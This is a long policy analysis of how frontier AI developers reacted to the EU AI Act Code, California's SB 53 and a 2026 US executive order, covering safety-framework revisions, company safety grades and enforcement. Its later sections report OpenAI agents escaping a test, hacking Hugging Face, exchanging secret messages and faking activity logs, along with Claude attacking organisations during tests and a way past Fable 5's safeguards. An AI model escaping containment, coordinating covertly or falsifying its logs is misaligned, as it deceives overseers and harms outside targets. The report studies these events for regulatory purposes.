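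A language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding for all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the others. As further checks, Claude models repeated the whole exercise three times and re-coded the disputed cases without seeing the earlier answers, and two different Claude models coded a sample of 50. No human coded the commitments independently of Zhu. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the study.

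The models agreed closely on which changes were material, but much less on whether a developer had announced a change. On the second question, agreement for the two models that coded the sample was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of their disagreements with Zhu were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, which affects the strict rate. Even so, their strict rates on the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes.

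The lenient rate depends heavily on how disputed cases are coded. While re-examining these cases, Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced, which lowered the lenient rate by about 20 percentage points and left the strict rate unchanged. People who know the frameworks well should repeat the coding before a regulator relies on either rate. The finding that most changes to existing promises loosen them is more robust, because 77% and 78% of such changes in the sample were still loosenings under the other models' codes.

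### Before and after California's law

On the strict reading, the silent rate rose from 60% to 67% after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It should have fallen if the law's duty to publish and justify material changes had made revisions easier to follow. The table uses Zhu's counts for the eight revisions that came with an account, and the totals for the lenient rate are sums of those counts.

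| Revision | Relative to 1 January 2026 | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Before | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Before | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Before | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| **All three** | **Before** | **153** | **60%** | **23%** |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | After | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | After | 27 | 48% | 11% |
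| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | After | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | After | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | After | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| **All five** | **After** | **239** | **67%** | **35%** |

This rise is not evidence that the law made developers less open, because it could easily be due to chance. The totals contain hundreds of changes, but a developer writes one account for a whole revision, so the changes within it are not independent. The comparison is effectively between three accounts from before the law and five from after it. There are 56 ways to pick three of these eight revisions as the "before" group, and 11 of them, about one in five, would show a rise at least as large as the real one.

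The two groups also contain different companies. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only after the law, and OpenAI only before it. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Google DeepMind's later revision was small, and small revisions are easier to describe fully, while Anthropic's was its largest yet. A company's reasons for revising, such as a new model or a rival's decision, could affect both the size of the revision and how the company describes the changes.

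The date California's law took effect is also a poor dividing line, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models had already applied for five months. Signatories to the EU Code are also asked for a changelog with every update, so a developer preparing for Europe might have changed how it described its revisions before then. Others might have needed more than a few months to adjust. The share of changes that loosened an existing promise fell slightly, from 78% to 72% with xAI's revisions included, but for the same reasons this is no evidence that the law worked.

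Even a much larger study might have found no effect, because SB 53 does not require what Zhu measured. A developer has to justify its changes but not list them. Heron's developer could explain in one sentence that it had made its testing "more flexible as the science matures" without telling readers which tests it had dropped. The EU Code requires a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, but a developer can write that in general terms too.

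Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the policy. A redline would satisfy this rule almost automatically. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written accounts omitted two. Such a rule would be predictable and take little work to follow. It would let regulators, rivals and customers see when a developer weakened a promise, but it would not prevent the developer from doing so.

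### What developers do

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images. Sixteen companies eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

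A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Wang and colleagues did not use journalists' reports or leaks, and they stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%.

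Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure fits the other results, because if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored more than two thirds, the average cannot be above 21%. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

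The highest average score, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half the companies made no models that generate audio or images and got the points automatically. Companies that did make them averaged 84%, still the highest for any commitment. Every company published some information about what its models could do, which also serves as advertising.

A company that scores zero for weight security may have poor security, or good security that it does not discuss. It may also have few weights of its own to protect, since the White House asked for the same commitments from companies in very different businesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full openness about security could weaken it, but they think most companies could disclose more without that risk, because for each of the three questions at least one company had already disclosed enough to earn the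 point.

The study also shows why a difference between companies' scores shouldn't be treated as the effect of a promise. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, averaged 74%, while the other signatories averaged 41%. Membership may have helped, but the members are also large companies with staff to write public reports, and several already worked on safety. Studies of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme faced the same problem.

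EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies and releases open models, criticised the Foundation Model Transparency Index for overemphasising things companies can fix on paper without making any real change. That index inspired Wang and colleagues' method, and the objection applies at least partly to their scores too. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children by joining a partnership, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. The scores are also two years old, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency about general-purpose models declined in 2025, after improving the year before.

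### Grades from a panel

The most recent grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in each area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

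| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Previous edition, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | No |
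| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | No |

Risk assessment is the area closest to conduct, because the panel considered tests that companies had run on their main models instead of tests they had promised. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, the highest grade in this area. The panel was harshest on existential safety, which covers plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. The best grade there was a D+. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors do.

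Between the two editions, while SB 53 was taking effect, four companies' overall grades fell and only Meta's rose. This comparison is no stronger than the one for silent revisions. The institute had added two indicators, on companies' responses to major incidents and on military uses of AI, and the panel criticised several companies for military work. OpenAI's lower grade might reflect a change in its safety practices, the new indicators, or the experts' higher expectations as its models improved.

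Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also criticizes the index, pointing out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. A panel with other views might have graded differently, though this does not make the grades wrong, since people who worry about a danger are often the ones who study it. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers cannot tell how far the experts disagreed. Stelling and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both gave reasons for every score, which makes their judgments much easier to check.

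Some of the indicators are only loosely related to safety practice. For example, a company scores higher if it answers the institute's own survey or endorses an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. The four companies that ignored the survey finished in the bottom four places. They may be less safe, less willing to talk, or both.

Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models. Its customers can download a model and build in the safety controls they need, so a grader who looks only at Mistral may miss the safeguards its customers add. This is a fair point about everyday errors, but a weaker one about catastrophic misuse, because a terrorist who downloads a model will not add safeguards. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports the reply of the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that the institute had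 contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to the survey.

The institute contrasts Mistral's last place with Europe's leading role in regulating AI. But the EU's rules also cover Mistral's American rivals, and the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission gained the power to impose fines under them, so Mistral's rank doesn't show that European regulation has failed.

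The grades for Chinese companies raise a similar difficulty. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for their safety frameworks, although neither had published one. According to the institute, their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own initiatives. DeepSeek, which operates under the same national rules, got an F. If graders give a company credit for the laws it operates under, readers can't use the grades to tell whether those laws changed its behaviour.

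Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and noted that more than half of them now take part. If he is right, scoring companies could itself improve their conduct a little. But he runs the project, and answering a survey is a small change in conduct.

### Disclosure, safety and the missing comparison

All of these studies rely mainly on what companies choose to make public, which is a sensible way to study openness but a much weaker guide to safety. Suppose two developers have models as capable as Heron. One publishes a detailed account of a filter that any determined user can get around in an hour, while the other has a filter that works but publishes nothing about it. The first developer would get more credit under every method described here, unless an outsider tested both filters and published the results.

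The gap could shrink as outsiders gain access. Starting in 2028, Illinois's auditors will see unredacted documents, and evaluators under the EU Code already test some models directly. Researchers could use their findings to check whether companies whose documents score well also have effective safeguards. If scores closely matched the quality of safeguards, the existing scores would become more useful, including those for past years. Until researchers check this, a regulator that rewarded high scores might mostly lead companies to write longer documents.

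The studies also lack a comparison group of frontier developers that the rules did not affect. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed. They recommend that future signatories disclose what they did differently because of their commitments, but those disclosures would be self-reported. Companies too small for the rules to cover would make a poor comparison group, because they may copy the larger ones or prepare for crossing the threshold.

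Researchers would struggle to measure SB 53's effect by comparing companies that earn slightly more than its threshold of $500 million a year with companies that earn slightly less. There are at most a handful on each side, and most of those will differ in what they build as well as in what they earn.

A comparison within each company is more promising. California requires a framework to cover ten subjects, and most developers also make commitments on subjects the law does not mention. Researchers could use Zhu's collection to compare how the two groups of commitments changed within the same revision. If a company kept the commitments that California covers but weakened the others, a general change in its attitude could not easily explain the difference. The comparison might still be distorted if developers edited the whole document at once or moved commitments from one subject to another.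 It would also show only whether the law had changed what developers wrote, such as what Heron's developer said about protecting the weights, and not whether the weights had become harder to steal.

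## What developers did when Europe and California published rules

The EU Code and SB 53 both went through months of public drafting before they applied, so developers had time to prepare, object or wait. Their responses are some of the most direct evidence available of how frontier developers react to rules they expect. But the evidence covers only a few companies, which had other reasons to act at the time, including stronger models and a series of security incidents in the summer of 2026.

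### From draft to deadline

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models were to apply from 2 August 2025. The Act left the details to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025. The experts who wrote the Code published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 but didn't finish until 10 July. Developers had known for a year that a rule was coming, but had the Code's final wording only 23 days before the duties applied.

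In California, developers could not be sure there would be a rule until Newsom signed SB 53, since he had vetoed SB 1047 the year before. Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, added its transparency duties on 9 July 2025, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. An early California State Assembly analysis describes the bill's penalty as unspecified, and a later one records late amendments that cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, according to Steptoe.

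| | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First public text of the main duties | November 2024 (first draft of the Code) | 9 July 2025 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 29 September 2025 (signature) |
| Duties apply | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Authorities can seek penalties | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Time from final text to duties | 23 days | 94 days |
| Time from final text to penalties | 388 days | 94 days |

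Developers knew that a rule was coming in Europe but not what it would contain, while in California they were unsure whether there would be a rule at all, as well as what it would contain. The earlier investment example implies more waiting in California, but this is hard to test because most large developers already had a safety framework and needed to add little.

### Who signed the Code

Developers' first public decision was whether to sign the Code, which has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three in the summer of 2025. When it signed, Google also warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

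xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. For the subjects it rejected, xAI has to show the Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act.

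The Commission, by contrast, had promised signatories more legal certainty and less paperwork than companies that proved compliance in other ways. It would mainly check whether signatories were following the Code. For the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. After that, signing might help reduce a fine but would not rule one out.

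A company that signs the Code knows better which evidence the Commission will accept, as the Commission promised, but it also takes on the detailed measures Kaplan objected to, which the Act does not spell out. A company that refuses can choose other measures but has to guess whether the Commission will find them adequate. Meta's refusal suggests that it cared more about what the Code required than about knowing what the Commission would accept, although companies also use objections like Kaplan's to bargain over how strictly a regulator will apply the rules.

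Whether a company signed is weak evidence about safety, because most signatories had already published frameworks and Meta, which did not sign, remained subject to the Act's duties. xAI's choice is more informative. It accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk but rejected those on copyright and transparency, so for xAI, at least, the safety duties were not the main obstacle.

### Which dates held

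A published deadline helps a developer plan only if the developer believes it. The EU tested that belief in 2026 by postponing some of the AI Act's deadlines through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package gave companies until 2 December 2027 to comply with the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Where such a system is part of a regulated product, they have until 2 August 2028. The first deadline was originally 2 August 2026, sixteen months earlier, and the second was 2 August 2027, a year earlier.

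The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, but according to the National Law Review, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. For eight months, a company selling recruitment software had to plan for two possible dates. Preparing for the earlier one meant spending money more than a year before it had to, which put it at a disadvantage to any competitor that bet on the delay. Fabrizio's study of the American electricity industry suggests that companies remember such reversals and invest less the next time a government announces a rule.

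However, the Omnibus did not postpone the main duties for frontier developers or the Commission's power to enforce them, which both took effect on the dates set in 2024. It also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. A frontier developer could reasonably conclude that the EU will postpone a deadline when companies and regulators are unprepared, but is less likely to do so for the most capable models.

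### The Commission's first questions

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

It used the mildest of these powers first. On 24 August it sent developers formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers before the regulator, describes supervision until then as very cooperative. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from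 stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can ask again and then fine it. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

These questions cover more than whether a framework exists. A developer that wrote that it "works with external evaluators" would have to say what it let them see. But the Commission has not published the answers, so only the regulator can use them to compare developers' promises with their actions.

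Incidents that summer were a harder test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during the company's own security tests. In October the Commission asked both companies about the incidents, and it sent more questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had been filing incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

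As that last remark suggests, any reporting rule is limited by what developers notice. Heron's developer can know the exact deadline and still miss it because nobody has noticed that Heron is on someone else's server. Good monitoring matters more here than clearer wording, unless the rule also requires the monitoring.

The incidents also exposed a gap in the law's predictability. Developers had known for two years when their duties would start, but in October 2026 they still could not be sure whether those duties covered an accident in their own laboratories. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude a model still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's response that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model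 gets out of the test and affects the EU market. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* points out that Article 55 also covers risks from the development of models.

Under the official's answer, a developer's legal position depends on where an escaped agent goes. If Heron breaks out of a test and attacks a server, the Act may not apply if the server is in Ohio but probably does if it is in Lyon. Nobody can predict where an escaped model will go, so the sensible preparation is to secure every test. This unclear rule could therefore encourage more caution than a clear exemption for testing would.

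By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expected proceedings to open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Politics may affect the decision, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement, which suggests that not everyone expected it.

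### Compliance frameworks

As the Californian deadline approached, Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its RSP. Developers write compliance frameworks to meet a legal duty and keep them separate from their voluntary policies. Zhu found that the framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

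OpenAI followed with its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect and about nine weeks before the EU could impose fines. The document serves as OpenAI's framework under Californian law and as the public summary of the framework the company must have under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law.

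The rules added little to OpenAI's thresholds for biology, which its new document restates from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. In that framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. Tier 2 of the new document uses practically the same words, and Tier 3 repeats the older "Critical" level. Heron would therefore reach Tier 2 at the same point as it would have reached "High".

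OpenAI did change its definition of harm. The Preparedness Framework covered disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new document starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the figures in SB 53. An attack that killed 60 people would count only under the new definition. But OpenAI did not lower the capability thresholds to match, so it is unclear whether the broader definition would change any decision about releasing a model.

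The document adds coverage of harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as the EU Code requires. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. But it sets no thresholds for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI also newly commits to consider every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, to reassess the whole framework every year, and to publish a list of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The six-month reviews could catch a real danger, for example if further training after release had made Heron much better at biology. Most of these additions, though, concern how OpenAI documents its safety work.

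Under the voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The new, enforceable document is weaker on this point. It contains no promise to halt development at Tier 3 and states only that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It is stricter in another respect, because it omits a clause that allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

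Meta and Google DeepMind also revised their frameworks after SB 53 took effect. Meta's revision contained a third of all the new commitments that Zhu counted. Meta may have been filling gaps to meet the law's list of requirements, or it may have had more to add because its first framework was thin. xAI has published no account of its revisions, but SB 53 requires it to justify any material changes it has made since 1 January 2026.

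Developers have good reasons to keep two documents. Legal definitions differ from the ones a developer's researchers find useful, and a statute with a computing threshold may leave out a model that the developer considers dangerous. A developer may also be more willing to try an ambitious policy if a failed experiment does not break the law. But readers may mistake the ambitious promise for the enforceable one.

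Suppose Heron's developer promises in its voluntary policy to pause training if Heron can help make a pathogen, but promises only "appropriate measures" in its compliance framework. Heron turns out to be able to help, and the developer carries on training. California's attorney general can penalise the developer for breaking the compliance framework, but would have to show that its measures were inappropriate, which is much harder than showing that it did not pause. The voluntary policy still carries some legal risk, because the statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general could use that provision if the developer told the public it was following its policy when it was not. The late amendments made this harder by exempting statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

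A court might also treat the two documents as one. OpenAI writes that together they describe its practices, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves releases. No court has decided whether such a reference makes a voluntary promise binding.

### Promises that the state can punish

A law that penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks could make their promises more reliable, or it could lead them to write vaguer ones. The first public dispute under SB 53 shows signs of both.

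In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards on such models, to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release, and accused it of breaking the framework and therefore California's new AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

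OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgment of its experts.

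The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world in completing tasks on its own, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous at all.

The accusation does not prove a breach, because OpenAI's reading might be right and its staff had evidence about the model that outsiders lacked. But whichever reading is correct, the case shows that ambiguous wording can help a company. If the text had required the safeguards for "every model rated High for cybersecurity", OpenAI would have had no defence based on autonomy. This gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer ambiguous wording when they draft the next version.

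The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May, is consistent with that worry. It has a detailed cybersecurity threshold but does not tie specific safeguards to each tier, so outsiders would find it hard to bring the February complaint again on the basis of this text alone. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, although Virkkunen describes external testing as a duty under the Act for the most capable models. The full framework that OpenAI keeps for the EU could be more specific than this public summary. The Midas complaint may also not have influenced the wording, since companies used phrases such as "may consider" long before anyone could penalise them.

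The evidence for greater reliability is weaker. Because of the law, OpenAI had to defend its reading of its own framework and say it was confident it had complied. A year earlier, it could have treated the complaint as a matter of opinion. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now commit to explain material changes within 30 days, in wording close to the statute's. A developer that delayed a release to avoid breaking its framework would be stronger evidence, but OpenAI released the model in February and argued about the wording afterwards.

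Zhu's counts cover too few revisions to settle the question.

Heron's developer, with $800 million in revenue, could face a maximum of $1 million for a single fine in California, while a fine of 3% of turnover in the EU would be $24 million. California mostly holds developers to what they chose to write, which gives them an incentive to write vaguely and reduce their legal risk. A vague framework offers less protection in the EU, where the regulator can also ask whether the measures are adequate, and it might even attract questions.

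### California's response to the Hugging Face hack

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53 (McGuireWoods, 2025), so the Midas Project could not sue OpenAI under the law. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta was then building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but the investigation he discussed was into sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot.

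At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, testified that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Yet the hack was the kind of event that a frontier safety law should bring to light. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board where they could leave one another secret messages, some 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

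The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The legislature had chosen this limit deliberately, since the late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. Another category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Steptoe quotes an exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and a lawyer could argue that the exception does not apply because such a test is not designed to elicit deception. The state would still have had to show the greater risk of catastrophe, so the official's reading is plausible, though not the only possible one.

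OpenAI did report to the EU, apparently about an event that officials in the United States did not think it had to report. As a large developer, it must also send California regular assessments of the catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, according to O'Melveny. These assessments might have given the state some warning, but the same late amendments removed them from public view.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. A spokesperson for the governor replied that the legislature had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed. About ten days after the hearing, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked for the law to go further, Fortune (2026) reports. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for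 California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, also concludes that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) refers only to "California laws" and does not name SB 53. Bonta also has powers outside SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed in 2025 to get approval for its restructuring. The agreement requires a committee inside the company to review each model's safety and security. It could constrain OpenAI more strictly than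 SB 53 does, but it applies to no other developer.

No case under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. This may mean that developers were following their frameworks, that the frameworks were too vague to break, or that the attorney general was still gathering evidence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymised figures on incidents developers report. A low figure would be hard to interpret, because it would exclude events like the Hugging Face hack.

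## What happened under unpublished federal review in the United States

The European and Californian rules were public before they applied, though it was unclear how an authority would interpret them. In June 2026, by contrast, the United States government restricted the newest models of two developers without publishing the standard it applied. These restrictions are the closest available test in frontier AI of how developers fare under a rule they cannot foresee.

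### The June executive order

The Trump administration had opposed regulating AI developers. CSIS traces its change of mind to April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that the White House then drafted an executive order requiring 90 days of testing and scrapped it in May. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off a signing because he did not want to slow innovation.

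On 2 June he signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would use it early.

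Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although several news reports describe them as coming before public release. If Heron's developer planned to give Heron to a few banks on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the review could start on 2 August under the order's wording, a month earlier than under the version in the news.

The order's tests cover only hacking. If Heron could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws, it would not be a covered model.

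Anthropic and OpenAI both called the order an important step, Fortune (2026) reports. The order's section on frontier models explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing, but a later clause left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations working on defensive cybersecurity.

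At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers this the first known American use of export controls of this kind, so Anthropic had no precedent to show what standard applied.

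CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Some reports nonetheless describe the government as taking the models off the market. Anthropic cut off every customer because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer that could check nationality might have kept its American users, but it would still have had to lock out some of its own researchers.

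Sources also disagree about how long the restriction lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says two weeks, while Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, says about three. By Anthropic's dates, the government lifted the controls after 18 days, on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. It is less clear when other users did, because Anthropic announced on 1 July that it had restored access to both models, but Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that Mythos 5 was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations.

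The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including competitors' models, and found that they could do the same tasks. The company, which was trying to get its product back on sale, concluded that the weakness was minor. But officials had reason to worry about more than the tasks in the report. One gap in the safeguards might have led to others, and by Anthropic's own account the underlying model could exploit software better than all but the most skilled human experts. Stopping access gave officials time to find out how far the problem went.

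Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that good, it is hard to see what standard Fable 5 failed on 12 June. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, but another developer could not use that statement as a guide.

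### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day the government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners, about 20 according to Quartz. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked for this limited release. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI began the general release on 9 July with the administration's approval.

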